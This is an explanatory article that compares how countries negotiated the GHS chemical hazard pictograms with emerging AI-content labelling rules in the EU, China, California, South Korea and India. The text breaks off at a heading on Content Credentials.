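# What the standardization of hazard pictograms teaches about labelling AI systems and outputs

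## What are hazard pictograms and AI labels, and why compare them?

A hazard pictogram is a small standardized picture on a container, vehicle or door that warns people of something that can injure them or damage the environment. One example is the skull and crossbones on a bottle of poison. Scientists, governments and employers have designed, negotiated and tested these symbols for about eighty years, covering chemicals, radiation and biological material. AI labels are much newer. An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or changed a piece of content, or that people are dealing with an AI system. YouTube says in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it began labelling in 2024, and the European Union made labels compulsory for some AI content on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026).

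Many countries base their rules for labelling chemicals on the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations text first published in 2003. Under the GHS, a bottle of a chemical that is poisonous to swallow, though not among the most toxic, carries a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed". According to *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), this combination is for substances with an acute toxicity estimate above 50 and no higher than 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The estimate is roughly the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals. Anyone who knows the system can therefore tell from the label what harm the contents can do, by what route,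 and about how bad it would be.

A fully AI-generated video in a social media feed might show people walking around an outdoor market and look like phone footage. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives almost exactly this example in its help pages of content that needs a label. YouTube would place its label over the picture on a Short and directly below the player on a longer video. The viewer learns from the label that AI generated a realistic-looking scene, or altered one in a way that matters, but can't tell from the label alone whether the market exists or whether the person who posted the video meant to fool anybody.

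These are different messages, but the designers of the two marks face many of the same problems. A stranger has to understand either mark in a second or two, and may not share a language with whoever attached it. Somebody has to decide when a label is required, find out whether people understand it, and deal with those who leave it off. Chemical regulators have decades of experience with these problems, much of it discouraging. AI labels are new and spreading fast. TikTok, in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), counted 1.3 billion labelled videos by November 2025. By July 2026 the figure was over 3 billion pieces of content, according to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that sets a standard for recording where media files come from.

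### The parts of a chemical label

*Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001), a draft by a working group of the International Labour Organization, defines a symbol as the graphic element alone and a pictogram as the symbol plus its border, background pattern or colour. On most GHS labels, the pictogram is a black symbol on a white background with a red diamond-shaped border. The larger diamonds on lorries and shipping drums follow separate transport rules, with their own colours and minimum sizes.

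The signal word comes next. It is "Danger" for the more severe hazards and "Warning" for the less severe, and some of the mildest categories have none. The hazard statement then describes the harm in a fixed phrase. For swallowing, the phrases are, from most to least severe, "Fatal if swallowed", "Toxic if swallowed", "Harmful if swallowed" and "May be harmful if swallowed". The rest of the label changes with the phrase. "Harmful if swallowed" appears with "Warning" and an exclamation mark instead of the skull, and "May be harmful if swallowed" has no symbol.

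The GHS strictly standardizes the pictogram, signal word and hazard statement, so that the same hazard is labelled the same way wherever the product comes from. It is less strict about precautionary statements, which give advice on prevention, spills and exposure (including first aid), storage and disposal. UNITAR describes the official list of these statements as guidance, although some national authorities have made particular statements mandatory. The label should also name the product and give the supplier's name, address and telephone number, so a doctor with a poisoned patient knows whom to call. The nearest equivalent on a video platform is the account name, which may be a pseudonym.

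Rules of precedence keep labels from getting crowded. In the United States, *Appendix C to §1910.1200* of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) workplace rules forbids "Warning" on any label that already has "Danger". It also forbids using the exclamation mark for acute toxicity if the skull appears, or for skin or eye irritation if the corrosion symbol appears. UNITAR's version of the skull rule is broader and excludes the exclamation mark for any hazard. Even when a pictogram is left out, the label must still include every hazard statement that applies.

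There are nine pictograms. The table follows OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard Pictogram* (2024), a reference card for American workplaces, with some technical terms simplified.

| Pictogram | What it looks like | Main hazards it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flame | A flame above a line | Things that catch fire, heat themselves or give off flammable gas |
| Flame over circle | A flame on top of a ring | Oxidizers, which make other things burn more fiercely |
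| Exploding bomb | A round bomb bursting | Explosives, and some unstable chemicals |
| Gas cylinder | A cylinder on its side | Gases and other chemicals under pressure |
| Corrosion | Liquid eating into a hand and a metal bar | Skin burns, eye damage, corrosion of metals |
| Skull and crossbones | A skull with two bones | Acute poisoning, fatal or toxic |
| Health hazard | A human torso with a star on the chest | Cancer, genetic and reproductive harm, breathing allergies, organ damage |
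| Exclamation mark | An exclamation mark | Irritation, skin allergies, drowsiness, milder acute poisoning |
| Environment | A dead tree and a dead fish | Harm to life in water (optional on US workplace labels) |

Some of these pictograms, such as the flame, show the hazard directly or almost directly. The torso with a star on it does not, and neither does the exclamation mark, which covers at least four different kinds of harm. The list of hazards behind the pictograms also keeps growing, because the United Nations revises the text every two years. Its experts recently adopted criteria for chemicals that contribute to global warming (United Nations, *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods*, 2025), and the eleventh edition came out on 12 September 2025 (CIRS Group, *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*).

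The label is supplemented by a much longer document, the safety data sheet. Its sixteen headings include composition, firefighting, accidental release, exposure limits, toxicology and disposal. Employers use the sheet to plan training and protection, and poison centres and emergency crews also use it. Workers can consult it for information that doesn't fit on the label.

Members of the public mostly have no training in chemical labels and no safety data sheet to consult. The ILO draft says the label is likely to be the only information a consumer gets in most cases, and that educating consumers is harder and less efficient than educating other audiences. Someone scrolling through videos is in the same position with AI labels. This affects how far the evidence on chemical labels applies to AI, because much of it concerns workers who had been taught what the symbols mean.

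### Hazard and risk

A chemical label is mainly about hazard, which is the built-in capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever the exposure. Risk is the likelihood of harm once exposure comes into it. The ILO working group relied on a short formula for the difference, which it took from the body coordinating the whole harmonization project:

$$\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} = \text{Risk}$$

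The formula is meant to show that cutting either factor cuts the risk, not to be calculated with actual numbers. Poison in a sealed bottle in a locked store is as toxic as the same poison in a glass on the kitchen table, but much less likely to kill anyone. A supplier can find out how toxic the substance is but can't know what each buyer will do with it, which is a good practical reason to put the hazard on the label and leave the exposure to the user. According to the working group, hazard communication succeeds when it alerts users to the hazard and to the need to limit their exposure.

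Some participants wanted labels to reflect more than hazard. Some countries labelled consumer products by the likelihood of injury, arguing that households need to know what is likely to hurt them in ordinary use. Others held that consumers have a right to know what a product can do, likely or not. The ILO draft records "a broad range of opinions" on this and no agreement. The GHS still allows both approaches. UNITAR notes that national authorities may take likelihood into account for consumer products, and the official text includes an example for long-term health effects. Medicines and food additives get no GHS label at the point where people take them deliberately.

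The formula's first term, hazard, is hard to fill in for the market video. The obvious candidate is the video's capacity to deceive, but there is no agreed test for that as there is for a flashpoint. Platforms and lawmakers use realism as a stand-in. Meta asks for a label on the realistic market video but not on a cartoon-style landscape. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes the EU duty as covering content that looks authentic but is not. Realism is a sensible stand-in because few people will mistake a cartoon for news footage, but it is a poor measure of harm. A fake clip of a bank director announcing that the bank has failed could look just as realistic as the market video, and it would get the same label.

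Exposure is easier to manage for videos than for chemicals because a platform can count and reduce views. Meta has begun to reduce them. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in December that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it.

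### Three kinds of AI disclosure

People use "AI labelling" for three different things, and arguments about it go wrong when they run together.

One is the visible label on an output, like the one on the market video. Its wording has caused problems from early on. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts that Meta introduced the label "Made with AI" in May 2024, then found that it was appearing on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had posted it. Meta changed the label to "AI info" to cover content either made or merely edited with AI tools. The new wording is more accurate but less informative. Fortune (2024) described the same confusion over the label "AI-generated" on TikTok, where it was unclear whether AI had made the whole thing or somebody had only retouched it.

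Another kind of AI label is the machine-readable mark, which is embedded in a file for software to find. One of the two main techniques is the watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself that is too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a detector to pick up. Because it is part of the content, it can survive some copying and editing. Only TikTok can read its own watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove but also means that other platforms can't use it.

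Provenance metadata is a record that accompanies a file but is separate from the picture. Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC* describes it as information on whether, when and how somebody created or edited the content. The C2PA standard for these records is called Content Credentials, and any platform that supports the standard can read the records.

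Content Credentials can also combine metadata with a watermark and a digital fingerprint, as Fortune reported. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and can use to match a copy without metadata to the original record. The edit history in a credential is the closest thing AI content has to a safety data sheet, since it gives a longer account than the short label. Presumably, most viewers either don't know it exists or don't know how to read it.

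Machine-readable marks and visible labels often work together, and the mark can determine what label viewers see. If a video's C2PA metadata shows that it was generated entirely by AI, YouTube adds a label that the uploader can't remove. If YouTube adds the label only because its own detectors flagged possible AI use, the uploader can correct it.

The remaining kind is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a bank's website. It applies to a participant in a conversation, and there may be no picture or file to mark. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026), new European rules require companies to ensure that systems like chatbots make clear to users that they are AI. Facebook's new "AI-generated Page" label, which Harrison Dupré also describes, falls between the kinds because it marks accounts that feature an AI-generated person, rather than a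 single video or a conversation. European law divides the duties between providers, who develop and supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Daws's *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (2026) reports obligations on both.

### Two limits of the comparison

The larger difficulty is that AI involvement is not itself a harm. The skull on a bottle indicates a measured or estimated capacity to poison, while "AI info" describes how something was made. An accurate AI animation of a beating heart would carry the label if it looked real enough, but a genuine video with a false caption would not, even though the video is the one that misleads people. AI labels also usually have no equivalent of "Danger" and "Warning" to separate serious cases from trivial ones.

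YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, and Meta penalizes people who leave the label off. Instagram's reason for labelling is closer to the right-to-know argument in the chemical negotiations than to any claim about danger. The company said in a statement that when content seems real, people "want to know whether it was made with AI" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). That is a good reason for a label, but it means that counting the injuries an AI label prevents isn't enough to judge it, and that making the label look like a hazard sign would suggest a danger nobody has established.

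The other limit is that some people want to deceive. A chemical supplier may be careless or want to save money on labels, but seldom gains from customers drinking the product. Someone who passes off a fake video as real does gain from the missing label. Digital marks are also easy to lose. TikTok acknowledges that labels can disappear when people edit a video or upload it again elsewhere, and calls this a common problem across the industry. Chemical labels go missing too, for example when a worker pours something into an unmarked jar. But the jar stays in one building, while an unmarked copy of a video can reach millions of people, and those who copy it further may not know it ever had a mark.

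Platforms try to detect AI content that creators haven't labelled, but they miss some of it and wrongly flag some content made without AI. Instagram already required labels, but Hutchinson notes that not all creators complied, so the company is acting more often on what its own systems find. It admits that those systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review.

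## How did countries agree on one set of chemical hazard symbols?

Before the GHS, one country could classify a chemical as toxic while another classified it as harmless. *Global Harmonisation of Hazard Communication*, a trade article from November 2000, lists how twelve sets of rules classified a substance that kills half the test animals given an oral dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

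| Classification | Rules |
|---|---|
| Toxic | United States, Canada, Japan, Korea |
| Harmful | European Union, Australia, Malaysia, Thailand |
| Hazardous | New Zealand |
| Slightly toxic if liquid, unclassified if solid | International transport |
| Non-toxic or not dangerous | India, China |

Under the GHS, a value of 257 falls in the same category as the bottle described earlier, so the substance now gets the same label in every country that has adopted that category.

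Transport was the one area that already had a common system. In 1953 the United Nations set up a committee of experts on dangerous goods, which first published its recommendations in 1956. By 2000 most member states had written them into their transport laws, and many developing countries also used them to label chemicals in workplaces, although they weren't designed for that. The recommendations dealt with dangers during a journey, so they covered fire, explosion and severe poisoning but not cancer or damage to fertility. For workers and consumers, the European Communities, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had each built their own systems.

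Because of these differences, companies had to repeat tests, make separate regional versions of a product and have staff learn several systems. A label in more than one language could even contradict itself. The effect on injuries is harder to establish than the commercial cost. According to the article, the differences "could conceivably result in major health/safety incidents". Some countries had no system at all, and one aim of the project was to give them one.

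### From a resolution to a United Nations text

Graczyk's *GHS and the World of Work* traces the project to a series of major industrial accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, after which many labour ministries called for an international system. In June 1989 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a resolution proposed by the government of India. It asked the ILO's director-general only to assess how big a job it would be to harmonize the existing systems. A year later the ILO adopted a Chemicals Convention, which requires chemicals to have labels that workers can easily understand but doesn't specify what those labels should look like.

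At the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, governments called for a harmonized system of classification and labelling, with "easily understandable symbols", by 2000 "if feasible". A coordinating group, with the ILO as its secretariat, divided the technical work among three bodies. The United Nations transport experts took physical hazards such as fire and explosion, which they had been classifying since the 1950s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took health and environmental hazards. According to slides from the United Nations (2017), it was chosen because of its earlier work on guidelines for testing chemicals. The ILO took labels and safety data sheets, and in 1998 it set up a working group of governments, employers and workers to draft them.

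The work ran behind the targets set at a 1994 conference in Stockholm, which were 1997 for the classification criteria and 2000 for the labels. By November 2000, the experts had largely finished only the criteria for single substances. Mixtures were still a major obstacle because the European and American methods of classifying them differed. This was a serious gap, since most chemical products that people buy, including paints and cleaners, are mixtures.

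The coordinating group finished its draft in 2001 and passed it to a new United Nations sub-committee of government experts, who disagreed at once about how far they could change it. According to the *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Second Session* (2002), Australia's expert argued that the sub-committee didn't have to accept the draft as it stood. The European Commission's representative then reminded them that their job was to implement and maintain the system, and that they should limit changes to clarification and format. The sub-committee adopted the full text in December 2002, and the United Nations published it in 2003, three years after the date set in Rio.

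### The building-block principle

Countries were not going to adopt identical rules for lorries, factories and kitchens, so the negotiators treated the GHS as a set of blocks, each with a type of hazard, a level of severity and the matching label. A country, or a sector such as transport, may choose which blocks to use but may not alter them. The ILO working group considered it "contrary to harmonisation" to use a different symbol, signal word or hazard statement for a hazard, or to move the cut-off for which products get the label.

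The transport rules, for example, covered swallowed poisons only if their lethal dose was 300 milligrams per kilogram or less. Regulators could keep leaving out milder poisons, but if they ever added those poisons, they would have to use the GHS label. They could also omit signal words and hazard statements, because transport labels convey most of their information through pictures.

In July 2002, the European Industrial Gases Association proposed exempting gas cylinders from signal words, arguing that a compulsory word causes trouble in regions with several languages. The proposal failed. Italy's expert noted that each sector would still apply the GHS as it saw fit, so a cylinder might not need the word in transit. The American expert replied that suppliers in her country had to label cylinders for the workplace before shipping them.

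In December 2001, Germany's expert read the draft to mean that each country could implement the GHS in its own way, and that exporters would have to follow the rules of whichever country they were selling to. The American expert and the European Commission's representative confirmed that this was the intention. Greece's expert hoped that the GHS would one day become legally binding, but the negotiators had considered a binding instrument and judged it impracticable for now.

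Countries agreed on what each warning would look like and what would trigger it, and each country kept the right to decide which warnings to require. This made the system less uniform than the word "global" suggests, but it let governments sign up without first giving way on everything their industries or ministries cared about.

The dispute over whether consumer labels should reflect hazard or the likelihood of injury ended in a similar compromise. The draft had an annex explaining how to base labels on likelihood. Italy's expert thought the annex irrelevant, and in July 2002 France's expert argued for removing it. After a long discussion, the sub-committee kept the annex and changed the main text. Under the new wording, all systems should classify chemicals by hazard, but authorities may authorize consumer labels "based on the likelihood of harm", according to the United Nations' *Report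 of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Third Session* (2002).

The GHS allows countries to classify a chemical the same way but label products containing it differently. Two countries can agree that an ingredient causes cancer, and one can still leave the warning off a household product because normal use exposes people to very little of the ingredient.

### The red diamond

Most of the negotiation was about criteria, but the label's appearance also caused difficulty. A drafting group proposed the diamond-shaped border only in January 2001, to make the symbols stand out. The shape matched existing transport labels, while the red border and white background were meant to distinguish the new pictograms from them. The ILO working group approved the idea in May and asked the transport experts for their opinion. In July the experts voted that it raised no concerns.

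The United States thought the vote was premature. Its expert explained why in a United Nations paper, *Study to evaluate the GHS Red Diamond Border Pictograms* (2001). Airlines told the staff who accept parcels to pull aside anything with a diamond on it. Firefighters, many of them volunteers with little regular training, had learned that a diamond meant immediate danger. By some estimates, the GHS criteria would cover ten times as many products as the transport rules did, although nobody knew the true number. A fire crew might evacuate a neighbourhood over a spill of crystalline silica, which is a cancer risk only as airborne dust. The crew might also mistake a cargo giving off poisonous gas for one with only long-term effects.

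The American government commissioned a study of whether this would happen, starting with emergency responders and then transport workers. It reported on the responders in the United Nations' *Global harmonization of systems of classification and labelling of chemicals* (2002) and proposed changes to the text, including more specific guidance on the design and placement of pictograms. The diamond was kept, and in December 2002 the sub-committee adopted some of the changes and left the rest, including a clearer distinction between transport labels and others, to a working group led by the United States.

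### The symbol for chronic health hazards

The sub-committee had much less evidence for its most disputed symbol. The GHS needed a symbol for cancer and the other serious harms that the torso with a star now covers. The negotiators had ruled out the skull and crossbones because they thought it suited only poisons with immediate effects. The coordinating group settled on two exclamation marks side by side, after what its defenders later called extensive debate.

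In December 2001, Sweden's expert objected that a double exclamation mark was too weak for effects that could kill, and showed three alternatives from an international advertising company. France and several other countries agreed that the mark was vague and that people could misread it. Its defenders answered that any picture would have to be gender-neutral and work across cultures, and that people in some countries might mistake the Swedish designs for warnings about other hazards. The double exclamation mark went into the draft provisionally, and Sweden kept looking for a replacement.

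In February 2002 Sweden sent four revised drawings to the participating countries and asked which they preferred. The favourite, according to the United Nations' *Nouveau symbole de danger concernant les effets graves pour la santé* (2002), was a silhouette of a person's upper body being destroyed from the inside. One respondent wanted it more gender-neutral, perhaps with a rounder head, and Norway suggested softening the head. A Dutch official wanted the figure "less friendly", with "nasty white holes" in it. The United States called the exclamation mark an excellent design, clear even when small, and warned that the human figures might mislead people about the hazard.

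In July, Sweden's expert told the sub-committee that 21 of 27 responding countries supported the half-length figure. But in Sweden's own table, only about a dozen countries ranked it first or joint first, so the 21 probably include countries that preferred another drawing but could accept this one. In the largest poll in the table, 206 people in the Dutch transport and chemical sectors replied, of whom 115 preferred the double exclamation mark and 74 preferred either the half-length figure or one of the other Swedish drawings.

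Zambia had asked a different group, ranging from office workers to farm workers and from educated to illiterate people. Its representative reported that workers "rely on what they see" and that the double exclamation mark had no impact on people without education. The reply gives no numbers, but the people Zambia asked would depend on a symbol more than Dutch chemical staff do.

At the July session, the argument was mainly about who would read the label. Canada and the United States defended an abstract mark because the negotiators had found no picture that conveyed all the harms. They added that a signal word and a hazard statement would appear next to the mark, that workers would be trained, and that the mark was easy to print and gender-neutral. Most of the other experts replied that in many countries large numbers of people couldn't read and very few workers received effective training.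 They also cited information from the International Atomic Energy Agency that the trefoil, the abstract radiation symbol, did not seem to warn untrained members of the public.

Britain, Australia and the United States still preferred the double exclamation mark but offered to look for a compromise. The American expert said she could not accept the Swedish figure. The sub-committee put off the decision, kept both designs as options and set up a correspondence group to find a third. The third design had to draw attention and show a human shape, so supporters of the double exclamation mark had lost part of the argument before the group began work.

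Twelve countries took part in the group, led by the sub-committee's chairperson, Kim Headrick of Canada. She had told Sweden that she preferred the double exclamation mark. According to the United Nations' *GHS Health Hazard Symbol* (2002), the members worked by email and teleconference from July to September. They screened about 30 proposals, refined about a dozen and cut those to three. They reached "sufficient agreement" on one, which went to the December session alongside the two existing options.

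The sub-committee adopted none of the three as it stood. Sweden brought two new versions of its half-length figure to the session, redrawn in response to the comments about gender. One had a profile, and the other was the plain bust on today's labels. Sweden's and Norway's experts clearly preferred the one with a profile. The sub-committee adopted the plain bust, which also appeared in a paper from eighteen countries, including the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Fourth Session* (2003) notes that Norway accepted this version "in a spirit of compromise".

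There is no sign that anyone tested the winning symbol for comprehension before it was adopted. Neither the July nor the December report mentions such a test, and one is unlikely because the redrawn figure reached the sub-committee in an informal paper for the same session at which it was adopted. The American study can't have covered the redrawn figure, because the work with emergency responders had finished by July. Sweden's survey asked people which drawing they liked, not what they thought it meant.

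The draft GHS already had a testing method as an annex, the United Nations' *Comprehensibility Testing Methodology* (2002), which the University of Cape Town had developed for the ILO. It included a module that testers could adapt for new hazard symbols, and it recommended interviewing the same people again after one month and after twelve. The ILO working group had also listed testing on target audiences as a step in standardizing any part of the label. But the sub-committee wanted to publish in early 2003, and a full trial with a twelve-month follow-up would have delayed publication past that date.

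The human figure may still have been the better choice. The little evidence about untrained readers, from Zambia and the atomic energy agency, favoured a picture over an abstract mark. But the experts chose a drawing their governments could accept, and did not find out how farm workers or shoppers would interpret it. Researchers later measured this in several countries.

### What made agreement possible

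The negotiators could reuse many existing symbols, because transport labels had already made the flame, the exploding bomb and the skull familiar. According to the American paper on the diamond, only three of the symbols covered hazards outside the transport rules: the exclamation mark, the dead fish and tree, and the one for chronic health hazards. The longest dispute over a picture was about one of these three. The negotiators dropped the St Andrew's cross, a black X that European labels used for harmful and irritant substances. It had little support because its meaning wasn't self-evident.

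Shared tests helped at least as much. The twelve sets of rules in the trade article labelled the substance differently, but they all used the same figure, 257 milligrams. Laboratories in different countries could follow the same OECD guidelines, so negotiators could argue about where to draw a line on a scale they all accepted. AI content has no such scale, so countries that want a common label for it have to agree on a description instead.

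Trade gave companies a reason to want a deal. The trade article predicted that the new criteria would be stricter than Europe's and put labels on more substances, but it also cited the expected benefits of having one system to learn and lower testing costs. Industry was also well represented at the July 2002 session, where most of the fifteen non-governmental organizations spoke for producers of goods ranging from soap to aerosols, and none was a consumer or environmental group. Workers had had seats in the ILO working group, but consumers depended on their governments to speak for them.

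Finally, the sub-committee was permanent, so the first edition didn't have to settle everything. In December 2002 it set up working groups on labelling, precautionary advice and safety data sheets, and scheduled unfinished questions, such as the potency of carcinogens, for the next two years. Delegates who lost an argument could raise it again later. At the December session, Norway's expert accepted some examples of label layouts but warned that she might reopen them, because her government hadn't authorized her to agree to such detail.

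The same process still produces the revisions. Experts work on proposals between sessions, the sub-committee agrees on amendments, and its parent committee adopts them for the next edition. Some amendments are tiny, such as a correction to the use of exclamation marks in the French text, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2013). Others change which products need a label, which the committee can do without anyone having to learn a new symbol. In December 2016, for example, it revised the criteria for flammable gases.

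## Which AI labels exist, and who decided what they look like?

The European Union, China, California, South Korea and India each have their own rules for AI labels, and an industry group has designed its own mark. No United Nations committee decides what the labels look like. The EU's process is the closest to the one for chemical hazard pictograms, because EU officials brought companies, researchers and civil society groups together to work on a common icon. The law they started from sets detailed duties to disclose AI but hardly describes the label.

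### The duties in Article 50

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 50 places two duties on providers and two on deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out these duties and their exemptions.

Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The exceptions are cases where this is obvious and systems the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses those systems to report crimes. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text that their systems generate. Crime-fighting systems are exempt from this too, as are tools that don't substantially alter the user's input or that only help with standard editing, such as spelling checkers.

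A deployer that uses AI to recognize people's emotions, or to sort people into categories by their biometric data, must inform those exposed to it. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and AI-made text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. According to *When marketing meets GenAI*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, the reviewer must at least check the facts, and correcting the spelling isn't enough. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

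These duties leave out many people. A travel agency that generates a realistic video of an outdoor market for an advertisement is a deployer, and must label the video if it counts as a deepfake. A hobbyist who posts the same video for fun is not a deployer, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. A platform that only passes on what others have made is not a deployer either, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks. The hobbyist's video can therefore be lawful without a visible label. The provider of the video generator must still mark the file, so whether viewers see a label depends on whether the platform reads the mark and shows one under its own rules.

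Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Newer systems had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time. The extension has now expired, but while it lasted, a company could be required to label a deepfake made with a tool that didn't yet have to mark its files.

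### How the EU got its icons

Article 50 requires disclosure "in a clear and distinguishable manner" but does not specify a design. The European Commission's AI Office therefore began work on a voluntary code of practice in September 2025 and appointed six independent experts to write it. The Commission lists the groups that answered its call for participants: AI providers, developers of marking techniques, associations of deployers, civil society organizations, academics and very large platforms. Other organizations could attend as observers. Member states commented through their seats on the AI Board, and some members of the European Parliament also contributed.

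*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, came out in December 2025, a month after the opening workshops. It proposed a common taxonomy with two classes, and the icon would show which one applied. "Fully AI-generated" meant content with no authentic human-made part. "AI-assisted" meant a mixture in which AI had affected the meaning, accuracy or emotional tone. This second class included face swaps, AI summaries of human writing, beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, and noise removal that makes an interview seem to have taken place somewhere else.

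Until the experts finished the icon, signatories could use a two-letter abbreviation in a language of their choice, such as "AI" in English, "KI" in German or "IA" in French. An appendix contained sample designs to start the discussion, including one from the free version of ChatGPT.

The taxonomy lasted less than three months before the experts removed it from the second draft (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The Commission presented the new draft as simpler, more flexible and less of a burden on signatories. A compulsory taxonomy would have been a burden because someone would have had to classify every item, and the boundaries between classes were unclear. The same noise filter could make a recording "AI-assisted" or leave it outside the rules, depending on what listeners would wrongly infer from the result. The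 second draft instead set rules for the design and placement of labels and proposed a task force to develop a uniform icon later.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), released on 10 June 2026, offers three icons. The basic one has just the letters "AI". The second adds the word "GENERATED", for content made entirely by AI, and the third adds "MODIFIED", for human-made content that AI has partly changed. The experts included the words after participants in user tests in several member states favoured them.

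The distinction from the first draft thus came back as an option. The experts encourage deployers to indicate whether AI generated or modified the content, but only the letters are necessary, and deployers may use their own design. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports that Bird & Bird suggested a possible commercial reason for keeping the distinction optional. A deployer forced to call a work "generated" might weaken its claim to copyright, because the word implies that the work had no human author.

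The icons do little to distinguish serious cases, such as a picture that could damage a career, from trivial ones, such as a picture that could at worst disappoint a tenant. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the "modified" icon suits both an authentic photograph in which somebody has used AI to swap in a politician's face and a photograph of an empty apartment that somebody has furnished with AI.

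The design rules are also looser than those for chemical labels. The two letters must be capitals of the same height, and anyone who resizes them must keep their proportions. Colour, typeface and size can vary as long as people can notice and read the label. English is the default unless national language law rules it out. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, presents a Slovenian-language set of icons and notes that deployers may use other clear and recognizable labels. A company that buys content from several agencies could therefore end up with lawful labels that don't match.

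The small sparkle that many apps use to signal AI is probably too vague to qualify. Friedman points out in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that it often means a feature runs on AI, and users can't tell from it whether AI made a particular piece of content. The European Commission's *Logos and icons*, which advises its own web editors, recommends avoiding most icons because they can be ambiguous, people from different cultures may read them differently, and words are easier to understand. The EU icons avoid part of this problem by using letters and words instead of a picture.

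### Where the label goes and what lies behind it

People must be able to recognize the label at first exposure, without clicking on anything. Bontcheva and colleagues want it on the content itself, for example in the top right corner, or in an overlay that appears to be on the content. In their first draft, platforms would have put the icon just outside the video frame. YouTube's label for longer videos is below the player, so under the final wording it would probably not be enough by itself for an ordinary deepfake.

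The label on a video must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertisements. Where possible, it should also reappear at regular intervals, because people join live broadcasts late and share short clips. The label on a text can go near the headline. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken notice at the beginning, in the language of the recording or in English. A deployer may use a distinctive sound instead if it also takes steps to teach listeners what the sound means. For a film or an exhibition, the disclosure can be in the credits, on the ticket or in a leaflet. None of these rules sets a minimum size or a duration.

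Providers who sign the Code must put at least two hidden marks in most images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark at all. Standards exist for signed metadata but not for watermarks, and a detector built for one company's watermark generally can't find another's. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared checking service or a pointer in the file that software can read to find the right detector.

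### China, California, South Korea and India

China made labels compulsory on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU. Its national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives measurements where the EU Code uses general terms. A visible label must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, and a word for "generated" or "synthesized". On an image or video, the label goes along an edge or in a corner, and its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shortest side is long. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, that is 54 pixels. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds at the start of a video. A sound recording can have either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

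The Chinese rules also require metadata that identifies the content as AI-made and names the service that produced it. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata. The notices they show viewers are graded by how sure the platform is, unlike chemical labels, which are graded by severity. A notice says that the content is AI-generated if the platform finds the metadata, that it may be AI-generated if the platform finds none but the uploader declares AI use, and that it is suspected of being AI-generated if the platform detects only traces of AI.

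California took nearly the opposite approach to visibility. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure containing their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label, which users may decline. If used, the label must be clear, conspicuous and hard to remove, but the law sets no size or position. According to Friedman, California moved the start date to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's.

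South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI and must mark its output. If synthetic sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality, people must be able to clearly recognize the notice. For other output, the implementing decree also accepts a machine-readable mark. Friedman puts the fines at roughly $20,000 per violation and notes a one-year grace period before enforcement. That period has not yet ended.

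In October 2025 India's government proposed the most conspicuous label of all, covering at least 10% of a picture or taking up the first 10% of a sound recording. The government dropped the percentage from the final rules, which have been in force since 20 February 2026. They require a prominent label, or a notice at the start of audio, along with permanent metadata where technically feasible. Indian law gives platforms much of the responsibility, whereas the EU's Article 50 doesn't cover platforms when they only pass on other people's content.

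### The Content Credentials mark

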